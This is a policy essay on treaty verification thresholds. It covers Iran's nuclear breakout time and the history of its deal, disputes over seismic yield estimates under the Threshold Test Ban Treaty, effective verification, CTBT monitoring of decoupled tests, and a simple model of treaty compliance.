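The deal addressed response time with a procedure called snapback. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) attached the deal as an annex and provided for relief from earlier UN sanctions. A participant that believed Iran was in serious breach was supposed to go through a dispute procedure of about 35 days first. It could then complain to the Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto a resolution continuing the relief, so Russia could not use its own veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

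These time limits add up to about three months, with 24 days for access and 65 for the sanctions. With a breakout time of one year, nine months would remain for the sanctions to have an effect. The procedures alone would have used up the earlier breakout time of two to three months.

### Why the enrichment level matters so much

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90%, the level for a weapon, comes at the beginning. Uranium at 3.67% or 20% is therefore closer to a weapon than the percentages suggest, since 3.67% looks very far from 90% and 20% looks less than a quarter of the way there.

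Seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the useful isotope. Enrichment raises that share by removing other atoms. At 3.67% enrichment, about 184 of the original 993 other atoms remain for the same seven atoms of uranium-235. About 28 remain at 20%, five at 60% and one at 90%. The work required is not strictly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but these counts show why so little work is left near the end.

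Published estimates of how much of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium has already been done at each level show the same pattern. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* gives about two-thirds for reactor-grade uranium, which includes uranium at 3.67%, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) gives about 90% for uranium at 20%. For uranium at 60%, the physicist Holdren gives 97% in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, and Goldston (2026) gives 99% in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*. The two use different assumptions, for example about the final enrichment level.

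The last column of the table applies these shares to a plant that would need a year to make one weapon's worth from natural uranium. It assumes the country already has enough material at the given enrichment level.

| Starting level | Share of the work already done | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural uranium) | None | 12 months |
| 3.67% | About two-thirds | 4 months |
| 20% | About 90% | 5 weeks |
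| 60% | 97 to 99% | 4 to 11 days |

The second row shows why the deal also needed a stockpile limit. A country with the same machines and unlimited uranium at 3.67% would be four months from breakout. The 300 kg limit is less than a third of what one weapon requires, so Iran would have had to make the rest first.

The table also shows that a negotiator who raised the cap from 3.67% to 20%, perhaps in return for something else, would give up most of the remaining time, even though the concession looks modest. Only weeks would be left at that point, and going from 20% to 60% would remove fewer of them than the first increase did.

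### From material to a weapon

A country that has enriched enough uranium for one weapon must still turn it into metal parts, build the rest of the device and make sure it works. Estimates of how long this takes vary more than estimates of enrichment time. Holdren cites a range from a month to a year once the material is available. Menton (2024), in *What Iran Should Learn from Iraq’s Escalation Playbook in the 1990s*, expects several months. Henderson, in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, reports that some analysts think Iran would need two years, while others suspect it has already done most of this work.

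The estimates differ partly because they are for different goals. A crude device for a test is easier to build than a warhead for a missile, and one device is easier than several. Levite's longer figure of 18 to 24 months is for fielding an arsenal. He bases it on Iranian documents that Israeli agents stole in 2018, which record a plan for five weapons.

If building the weapon takes another six months, a breakout time of one year gives other governments a year and a half to respond. Negotiators still had good reasons to count only the enrichment time. Enrichment plants are large, and inspectors can measure their output. Weapon design, as Menton writes, can go on at small undeclared sites or military bases where outsiders would struggle to find it. A country could also do much of this work while it enriches, which would eliminate the extra months.

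Section T of the deal's annex covers weapon design. It bars Iran from simulating nuclear explosions on computers and from developing certain explosives, measuring equipment and neutron sources that a bomb would need. Some of these have civilian uses, which the commission could approve. Section T sets no numerical limits and, unlike the limits on enrichment, has no expiry date.

Levite reports that nobody ever monitored whether Iran kept to Section T. He thinks doing so could add more than a year of warning. It would require Iran to open military sites and give inspectors access to its scientists, and Iran has resisted both. The part of the deal closest to the actual danger was therefore verified the least, and the deal relied mostly on a proxy, enriched uranium.

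### How much is enough for one weapon?

Any calculation of breakout time needs a figure for one weapon's worth of material. Most calculations use the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more). About 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium contains that much uranium-235.

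The IAEA plans its inspections with these figures. It aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that could go into a weapon almost directly. The goal is three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, which needs chemical treatment first, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. These periods roughly match the time a country would need to turn each material into weapon parts, so the agency applies a version of the breakout condition to every country it inspects.

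By 2025 Iran could have produced a weapon's worth of material in days, so an inspectorate that only met its standard monthly detection goal would have discovered the diversion after the material had been produced.

Critics have long argued that the quantities are too large. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that the agency should cut its figures to about one-eighth. Lincy and Milhollin assume 16 kg of highly enriched uranium in a finished weapon, and report that some experts think a capable team could build one with considerably less if it accepted a smaller explosion.

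If a weapon needs half as much material, a year of breakout time becomes roughly six months under the same treaty limits. The amount assumed per weapon also changes estimates of how many weapons a state could make. Goldston calculates that Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% would make nine, while Holdren, who assumes less material for each, estimates 11 to 14.

The IAEA answers that the quantities include material a country would lose in processing and manufacture, so they are not the minimum inside a bomb. They describe the first weapon of a country without experience, and skilled weapon states can use less. Smaller quantities would also raise costs, because they would require more frequent inspections and more precise measurements in every country with nuclear plants, including many that nobody suspects.

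This argument is a reasonable defence of an administrative standard for inspected plants worldwide, but it is weaker when the same number is applied to a country that has already studied how to build a bomb.

### What happened to the limits

The first problem after the deal took effect on 16 January 2016 was a small excess of heavy water, a form of water used in some reactors. The annex estimated that Iran needed 130 tonnes and required it to offer any excess for export. IAEA inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 in November. Both times, Iran shipped heavy water abroad and the stock fell below 130 tonnes again. Because the annex gave the figure as an estimate of Iran's needs, it was open to argument whether 130 tonnes was a strict cap.

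Heavy water is many steps away from a bomb, and an excess of 0.1 tonnes did not shorten breakout time. But the episodes show that inspectors could detect an excess of less than 1%, and that Iran would correct the excess while it still valued the deal.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal, although Iran was complying, and began to restore American sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then exceeded them one at a time. Most of the dates below come from Lincy and Milhollin.

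| Date | Iran's step | Limit in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | Stockpile exceeds 300 kg | 300 kg |
| July 2019 | Enriches to as much as 4.5% | 3.67% |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow | None there |
| January 2020 | Rejects any limit on centrifuges | 5,060 enriching |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20% | 3.67% |
| February 2021 | Stops the deal's extra inspections | Inspections for 15 years or longer |
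| April 2021 | Enriches to 60% | 3.67% |
| June 2022 | Removes the deal's monitoring equipment | Continuous monitoring |

Iran announced most of these steps in advance and continued to allow the extra inspections until 2021, which Menton says turned the IAEA into a stenographer of Iran's breaches. Detection time was therefore close to zero, and breakout time was still near a year in the summer of 2019, so the condition held by a wide margin.

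There was still no response. Britain, France and Germany started the dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the dispute to the Security Council. They blamed Washington for the crisis and hoped to save the deal. The United States tried to trigger snapback itself in August 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members said it could not do so because it had left the deal.

In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could make one weapon's worth of fissile material in about 12 days, down from about 12 months in 2018. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew by almost half between the IAEA's February and May 2025 reports, to 408.6 kg. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

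The three European governments triggered snapback, a 30-day procedure, on 28 August 2025, six years after the first major breach and about seven weeks before their right to do so expired. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid. The Council failed to agree on an extension, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. In the Washington Institute's *A “Good Deal” with Iran?*, Zohar Palti, a former intelligence chief at Israel's Mossad, argues that Europe's long hesitation had already made the sanctions irrelevant.

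As the negotiators intended, the thresholds kept Iran about a year from a weapon's worth of material for as long as Iran observed them, and they made each breach obvious. They could not keep the United States in the deal or get European governments to punish Iran for breaches that followed the American withdrawal, but neither failure was the fault of the 3.67% enrichment limit.

The history exposes one technical weakness in the breakout condition, which describes a single dash to a weapon from the permitted level. Iran instead moved its starting point closer to a weapon in small steps over several years. No single step was large enough to justify a war, and each one left less time to respond to the next. A year of breakout time is therefore worth less if other governments wait for a dash. They would need to respond to the early steps, when the danger is still remote and the case for harsh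 measures is weakest.

The limits were also temporary. The one on centrifuges would have expired in January 2026, and those on enrichment level and stockpile in January 2031. President Obama acknowledged in an April 2015 interview that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years. Palti regards such periods as far too short and wants at least fifty years. Supporters hoped that Iran's interests would change over a decade or more, or that a second deal would at least become possible. Because the United States withdrew, nobody can know whether they were right.

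### Is breakout time the right yardstick?

Estimates of breakout time are based on the assumption that Iran would use the plants it has declared. A brief from Brandeis University argues that Iran would be more likely to use secret plants, because inspectors and foreign intelligence services would quickly notice a breakout at declared ones, which would invite heavier sanctions or an attack. American intelligence agencies have also considered secret plants the likelier route since 2007. Iran built Fordow in secret until Western governments exposed it in 2009. Lincy and Milhollin add that no country has ever rushed to make a weapon by diverting material under inspection.

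The Stimson Center, an American think tank, points to earlier cases in which inspectors missed most of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and Syria had not declared its secret reactor when Israel destroyed it in 2007. JINSA (2026), an American advocacy group that favours a harder line on Iran, accuses successive administrations of focusing on known enrichment sites.

But if inspections deter dashes from declared plants, we would also expect to see none. A country that cannot safely use its declared plants has to build secret ones and supply them with separate centrifuges and uranium. The 2015 deal made that difficult by requiring monitoring of centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore for 25. These clauses got less attention than the 3.67% enrichment limit, but they may have mattered more against a secret programme. However, Iran's second-generation centrifuge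 can do the work of the first in about a fifth of the space, which makes a secret plant easier to hide.

Estimates of breakout time also vary. In 2025 Béchard reported in Scientific American that the Institute for Science and International Security had calculated that Iran could make enough material for one weapon in two to three days. Lincy and Milhollin estimated about a week for five weapons. Both figures are theoretical minimums, and real plants break down. The variation hardly mattered by then, because no diplomatic response fits into either period. It matters a great deal when an agreement is meant to keep breakout time at a year and a different assumption about the weapon would reduce the estimate to six months.

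The end point of breakout time is also partly a convention. Holdren explains that uranium enriched to 60% could fuel a weapon without further enrichment, although the weapon would be heavier or less powerful. On that view, Iran's breakout time was already zero.

Finally, breakout time measures what a country could do, not what it wants to do. Japan keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium in the country, roughly a thousand significant quantities, and few governments worry about it. According to Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, American intelligence concluded in March 2025 that Iran had no weapons programme and would need at least a year before it could build a bomb. By then Iran had spent several years within weeks or days of having enough material for one, and it had not broken out. A theory that predicts a breakout whenever the condition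 fails would have been wrong throughout that period.

Those who rely on breakout time can answer that a government's intentions can change much faster than its capacity. Outsiders also judge intentions badly. Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme left in 2003, but its refusal to cooperate with inspectors helped convince Washington that it did. Breakout time is useful for showing how little time would remain to respond if a government decided to build a weapon. It becomes misleading when officials treat a short breakout time as evidence that the government has already decided to build one.

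Hinderstein (2025), in *Five Lessons for the Current Iran Nuclear Talks*, writes that the negotiators "built (and sold)" the 2015 deal on breakout time, but that breakout time may no longer be the right measure. She argues that Iran's engineers have learned too much about building and running centrifuges, and that neither a treaty nor bombing can remove that knowledge.

### A margin that no limit can restore

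In 2026, the newsletter Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short* quantified the problem by comparing three sets of limits with a deliberately simple model.

| Limits | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| The 2015 limits, with Iran's abilities in 2015 | About a year |
| The same limits, with Iran's current abilities | 4 to 5 months |
| No centrifuges and no enriched uranium at all | 6 to 7 months |

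The last row shows the fullest version of a proposal that American and Iranian negotiators had been discussing, with no enrichment for a period and no enriched stocks. This is the strictest possible limit on enrichment, yet it provides little more than half of the original margin because Iran can now install better centrifuges much faster and would quickly rebuild from zero.

The result depends on Iran having enough centrifuges in storage or being able to make them. Nobody outside Iran knows whether either is true, because most IAEA monitoring of centrifuge production ended in 2021 and air strikes have since damaged the factories. If Iran has few machines left, breakout would take longer. The newsletter acknowledges that the model is crude but says the comparison would hold with better figures. That seems fair, since the same simplifications apply to all three rows, although the doubt about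 stored machines affects only the last two.

If this is right, lowering the cap can no longer satisfy the condition as it did in 2015, and negotiators would have to gain time to respond in other ways. Hinderstein would put more effort into verification, including checks on the steps that turn uranium into a bomb. Levite proposed in 2021 that Iran send its advanced centrifuges, their parts and the equipment for making them to a third country, which would lengthen breakout time because Iran would need longer to restore its enrichment capacity. Palti would ban advanced centrifuges, close deeply buried sites and let inspectors arrive without notice. He says his list would be enough to prevent a breakout, but that Iran is unlikely to accept it.

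## Measurement error: which lines can be checked

Inspectors can measure few treaty quantities as precisely as they measured Iran's heavy water. A monitoring government usually has only an estimate, which may be too high or too low, and must use it to decide whether to accuse another country of a violation.

Negotiators choose the line, and each monitoring government then chooses an alarm level, the measured value at which it will call something a breach. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, compares this to how police enforce a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Police don't ticket a driver clocked at 58.7, because radar and speedometers are both slightly inaccurate, but they do ticket drivers above 65. By that standard, an estimate of 160 kilotons is weak evidence that a 150-kiloton limit was breached,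 and a breach would seem probable only at an estimate of 180 to 190.

Setting the alarm level further above the line reduces false alarms, which are accusations against parties that complied, but increases missed violations. Better measurement can reduce both errors. Tests of what an AI system can do are subject to the same errors.

### Estimating a yield from abroad

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 led to more than a decade of argument about such errors. Seismologists could already detect tests much smaller than the treaty's limit of 150 kilotons, so the difficulty of detection did not require a limit that high. In 1985, instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 km away. But both governments wanted to keep developing warheads, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that the limit had not prevented this. The limit also took effect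 21 months after signing, which left time to finish testing larger weapons.

Detecting a test is easier than estimating its yield. A seismologist first measures the size of the waves at many stations, corrects for distance and averages the results into a magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so one whole step means ten times as much ground motion. The seismologist then converts magnitude into yield with a formula:

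magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + correction for the test site

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. American seismologists had data from their own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara, but the Soviet Union had announced the yields of only a few of its tests.

Estimating the size of Soviet tests from Nevada data made them look too big. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, so it transmits seismic waves strongly. An explosion there registers about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units higher than the same explosion in Nevada.

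Seismologists commonly assume that magnitude rises by about 0.75 when yield rises tenfold. On that assumption, an uncorrected difference of 0.35 in magnitude would make a 150-kiloton Soviet test look like one of roughly 440 kilotons. A correction that was too small by 0.1 would make it look like one of roughly 200 kilotons.

Negotiators could have avoided converting seismic magnitude to yield by writing the limit as a magnitude. In 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75. Under such a rule the parties would not have needed to agree on yields, but the largest Soviet tests allowed in Kazakhstan would have had only about a third of the yield of the largest American tests allowed in Nevada.

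The geological difference causes a systematic error, which shifts every estimate in the same direction, whereas random errors make some estimates too high and others too low. Seismologists express the remaining doubt as a factor of uncertainty. A factor of 2 means that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95% of cases.

Combining different kinds of seismic wave reduces random error. At the Nevada site, the three usual methods had error factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13 separately, and 1.33 when combined in a weighted average. Combining methods cannot remove systematic error. To do that, seismologists need to calibrate the test site by recording explosions there whose yields they know from another source.

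### Where to set the alarm

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that all the error is random and that estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Factor of uncertainty | Alarm level | Chance of accusing a legal 150 kt test | Chance of catching a 225 kt test | Chance of catching a 300 kt test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 kt | 50% | 87% | 98% |
| 2 | 200 kt | 21% | 63% | 87% |
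| 2 | 300 kt | 2.5% | 21% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 225 kt | 2.5% | 50% | 92% |
| 1.3 | 195 kt | 2.5% | 86% | over 99% |

If yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of 2, a government that sets its alarm at the legal limit will get false alarms from half of all tests conducted exactly at that limit. Raising the alarm to 300 kilotons almost eliminates these false alarms, but a test 50% over the limit then has only a 21% chance of triggering it. If the uncertainty is a factor of 1.3, the government can lower the alarm to 195 kilotons without increasing false alarms, and the same test has an 86% chance of triggering it.

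Even a 2.5% false-alarm rate can produce mostly false accusations when cheating is rare. Suppose a country conducts 98 tests at exactly 150 kilotons and two at 225. With an uncertainty factor of 2 and an alarm at 300 kilotons, the expected result is about 2.5 false alarms and 0.4 genuine ones, so roughly six in seven accusations would be wrong. With a factor of 1.3 and an alarm at 195, false alarms would still slightly outnumber genuine ones. This example is close to the worst case, because real countries also conduct many smaller tests, which hardly ever trigger the alarm.

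Repeated cheating is easier to catch. A country that conducted ten tests at 225 kilotons would have about a 90% chance of triggering the 300-kiloton alarm at least once. In 1987 a Pentagon official told the Senate that, with a factor-of-2 uncertainty, a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or less. The chance of three such tests in a row all being estimated that low was about 1 in 64,000.

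These odds depend on the error being random. If the United States applied too large a correction for Soviet geology, it would underestimate every Soviet test, and a Soviet government that knew this could exceed the limit repeatedly. It could not rely on random error in the same way, because a 300-kiloton test might also look like one of 450. This is the main reason to fund calibration before trying to reduce the remaining scatter.

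Negotiators also foresaw that designers could not predict a new device's yield exactly, so a test planned for 145 kilotons might reach 155. The two governments therefore agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year would not be considered a violation", though either side could still ask for consultations about them. This understanding let a government treat a small excess as an accident, but a dishonest government could use it to excuse a deliberate breach. The Office of Technology Assessment advised choosing a limit that would bring no special military benefit if a test slightly exceeded it.

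### The case against the Soviet Union

In a March 1987 report to Congress, the Reagan administration called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the treaty, for two main reasons. Several Soviet tests had registered magnitudes well above those of American 150-kiloton tests. The largest tests in Kazakhstan had also grown after the treaty's first two years, so if the early tests had been at the limit, the later ones had to be above it.

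The first argument depended on the correction for geology. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, but the same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. With a correction of 0.35, the seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues estimated that the six largest tests in Kazakhstan averaged about 150 kilotons. They had chosen 0.35 to make their estimates from waves that pass through the deep rock agree with estimates from surface waves, which mostly avoid that rock.

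A country that tests up to the limit and no further would probably produce such results. If it conducts 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the factor of uncertainty is 2, there is a 92% chance that at least one will be estimated at 225 kilotons or more. Statisticians at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examined the whole series of Soviet tests and concluded that it was consistent with the limit.

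The increase in yields was weaker evidence because yields in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and because the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from its Arctic site.

The American government was divided over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls the dispute in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA doubted that a violation was likely, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office believed it was. President Reagan sided with the second group. Hafemeister says the correction in use was much too low, and suspects that the administration wanted to relieve the pressure to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's proposal for a complete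 test ban. He is a critic of the decision, so his account of the motive needs more caution than his account of the split.

### Measuring at the test site

The administration wanted to measure the yield of Soviet tests on site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens its working length. Engineers use the rate of shortening to determine how fast the shock wave is spreading, and calculate the yield from that speed. The system's claimed uncertainty was a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons.

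CORRTEX could measure a test only if foreign personnel were on site with equipment, and it could not detect a secret test elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment preferred to use it on a few explosions to calibrate seismic methods, which could then measure other tests about as accurately without site visits.

The administration had also tightened its accuracy standard from a factor of 2, which American officials had regarded as adequate in 1974, to a factor of 1.3. Many observers believed that it had chosen this figure because CORRTEX could achieve it. That is a poor way to set a standard, because the required accuracy should depend on how much harm an undetected breach would do.

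In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country exploded a device at its own test site while visiting scientists from the other measured the explosion. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) gives a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion on 14 September, calculated from seismic waves using calibration curves from before the experiment. The United States dropped its charge in 1990. Hafemeister attributes this to the CORRTEX measurements and a proper correction for geology, though he thinks the seismic evidence should have been enough.

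In June 1990 the two countries signed a new protocol to the treaty. It gave each side the right to measure the other's tests at the test site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, to inspect the site if the planned yield was above 35 kilotons, and to use seismic stations inside the other country. The treaty entered into force that December, but the Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test in October, so the United States never used the protocol to measure a Soviet test.

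The 150-kiloton limit had not changed, but better knowledge of the rock under Kazakhstan was enough to change the assessment of both old and new tests from likely violation to compliance.

### Effective verification

No monitoring system catches every breach, so governments have to decide which breaches theirs must catch. In 1979 Harold Brown, the US Defense Secretary, defended a proposed treaty by arguing that American monitoring would detect any cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, in time to respond. He called this "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration replaced the term with "effective" verification, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes as a stricter test with more emphasis on on-site inspection.

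The usual definition of effective verification comes from Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, in the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty. If the other side exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to be able to detect the violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The CIA's *DDCI STATEMENT BEFORE THE SENATE SELECT COMMITTEE ON INTELLIGENCE* gives nearly the same definition, and adds that the ability to detect and respond also deters cheating. Despite the change of name, Nitze's standard is very close to Brown's. Both require detection early enough to act, as the breakout condition does.

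The standard makes the factor of uncertainty easier to judge. A factor of 2 around 100 kilotons covers 50 to 200 kilotons, while the same factor around 1 kiloton covers only 0.5 to 2. A country would usually gain much less by cheating within the smaller range.

Critics object that the standard excuses cheating. A government that wants to preserve a treaty can dismiss almost any breach as insignificant, and a rival that is never challenged over small breaches may go on to larger ones. Secretary of State James Baker partly accepted this objection in 1992. He repeated Nitze's definition to the Senate but added that monitoring should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

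A radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia is a good test of the objection. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and the Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar far inland. Hafemeister calls it a clear violation that would not have helped to shoot down American missiles. The United States protested for years anyway, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The protest was consistent with Nitze's definition, which covers only what monitoring must be able to detect and does not require governments to ignore other violations.

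Monitoring of the INF Treaty also missed a transfer of missiles. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23s, a type that the treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. Until then Washington had not known that the Soviet Union had transferred any to its allies. Three allies had 72 in total. The American government accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith and of a probable violation. The treaty's inspectors had been at work for more than a year by then, but they had the right to inspect only declared Soviet sites.

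Hafemeister compares the 72 missiles with the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed, and argues that the treaty was still clearly worth having. He adds that American negotiators had not asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss similar missiles in West Germany. The comparison is fair as a judgement on the treaty but less reassuring about verification, because the United States did not know that it had missed so few missiles until their owner announced the number.

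### A limit of zero

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any yield. This is a much simpler legal line than a 150-kiloton limit. A country that identifies a nuclear explosion does not need to estimate its size, and there is no permitted maximum for tests to cluster just below.

The difficulty is now deciding whether a nuclear explosion took place. Small earthquakes and mining blasts are common, and a weaker signal resembles more of them. In August 1997 American officials suspected that a tremor near Russia's Arctic test site was a nuclear test. It turned out to have come from under the sea, more than 100 km from the site, and was almost certainly an earthquake.

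A country can also hide a test by decoupling it, which means exploding the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. This can make the seismic signal 70 times weaker at low frequencies. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment evaluated how far a seismic network could overcome such methods.

| Yield of the test | Judgement in 1988 |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kt | Foreign stations can monitor it with high confidence; no way of hiding it is credible |
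| 1–2 to 10 kt | Needs stations inside the country and rules on large industrial explosions |
| Below 1–2 kt | A network might detect a muffled test but could not confidently identify it |

Instruments have improved since then, but some explosions will always be too small to detect. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper from the Livermore laboratory, therefore calls a verifiable total ban "a contradiction in terms". That is correct if verification means certainty. Under the standard of effective verification, a government can accept the ban if it expects to lose less from tiny secret tests than it gains from stopping larger ones. A panel of the US National Research Council supported that view in 2012, concluding that Russia and China would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton to develop strategic weapons beyond their existing experience.

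Governments also dispute what zero means, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets the ban as covering any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. This interpretation allows "subcritical" experiments, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material without starting such a reaction. An experiment slightly over that boundary, inside a steel vessel at a known test site, might release as much energy as a few kilograms of TNT. A distant seismometer would not distinguish it from a legal experiment.

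In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to a zero-yield standard for nuclear testing, but published no evidence. Russia denied the accusation. In November 2025 President Trump said that Russia and China were both testing in secret.

### The tremor of 22 June 2020

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it, NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* reports. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion 720 km away at the Lop Nor test site, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and ruled out mining and earthquakes. China called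 the claim unfounded and accused the United States of looking for an excuse to resume its own tests.

The station belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors the ban. In its first statement, on 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. It said the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield.

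In a second, more detailed statement on 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, and that these data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence. The two statements are compatible, but a reader could easily have taken the first as clearing China. For events too small for the network to identify as tests, a lack of evidence does little to show whether a test took place.

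According to Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, a test may have been too weak for the network to detect, the organisation's analysts may have missed it, or there may have been no test. Decoupling makes these possibilities harder to tell apart, because a weak signal could come from a small blast in solid rock or a much larger one in a cavity. Yeaw's confidence may rest on additional data he mentioned, but the public evidence does not settle whether there was a test.

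Inspectors on the ground might settle a case like this. The treaty allows them to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres if 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council agree. But they can do so only once the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the explosion took place in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled, or muffled, nuclear test. If seismologists learn to recognise the signature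 of such a test, they could also look for it in the recordings from 2020.

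## Lines set too strictly: refusal, breach and withdrawal

A government that finds a line too strict can refuse to join a treaty, join and cheat, or join and later leave. Negotiators therefore have reason not to set every line as low as they can, even though a lower cap lengthens breakout time and a cap of zero means inspectors don't have to estimate how far over the line a country has gone.

Refusal, breach and withdrawal harm the other parties differently. When a state refuses to join, the others at least know that it remains free to do as it likes. Cheating leaves them falsely reassured, possibly for years. A withdrawal usually comes with some months' notice, but by then the other parties may have scrapped weapons of their own.

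### Two conditions

A state joins an agreement, and stays in it, if

D − F − M > N

D is what the state gets from the deal, mostly restraint by its rivals. F is the value of the activity it gives up, M is the cost of being monitored, in secrets as well as money, and N is what it would get with no deal. Once inside, it complies if

G < p × P

where G is the gain from a breach, p is the chance that others detect it and P is the penalty they then impose.

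Nobody can measure these quantities, so this example uses invented numbers to show how they interact. If others have a 30% chance of detecting a breach and would impose a penalty worth 20, the expected penalty is 6. The state would then respect a line if breaching it gained 4, but not if breaching it gained 10. The table keeps the penalty at 20, sets the value of no deal at 0 and assumes that a state that cheats regains exactly the activity it gave up.

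| Line | Gain from a breach | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Value of joining (D − F − M) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4 | 30% | 6 | 16 − 4 − 2 = 10 | Joins and complies |
| Strict | 10 | 30% | 6 | 18 − 10 − 2 = 6 | Joins and cheats |
| Strict, with closer monitoring | 10 | 60% | 12 | 18 − 10 − 9 = −1 | Refuses to join |

In the last row, closer monitoring removes the temptation to cheat but burdens the state so heavily that it no longer wants the deal. The enforcement breaking point is the threshold at which the gain from a breach equals the expected penalty. Enforcing a stricter line requires better detection or a heavier penalty.

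Heavier penalties are hard to find, because often the worst the other parties can do is end the agreement. That does little harm to a state that was getting little from the agreement. So a strict line can lower the penalty for a breach while raising the gain from it.

### Do governments break treaties on purpose?

Both conditions assume that governments calculate. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that most breaches result from calculation. Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule unless someone gives them a strong reason to reconsider it. No state has to sign a treaty, and years of negotiation usually shape the text to terms the parties can accept. Officials also feel bound by law, much as other people do. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove either that states generally comply or that they break their word whenever it benefits them. They adopt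 the first view as a working assumption because it is more useful for improving treaties.

On their account, most apparent breaches have one of three causes. The first is ambiguous text. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, required early-warning radars to stand on the "periphery" of the country, and the Soviet Union put some of them as far as 400 km from the border. The second is that the government lacks the capacity to comply. A state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. The third is that such changes take time, and a government may still be on its way to compliance when a deadline passes.

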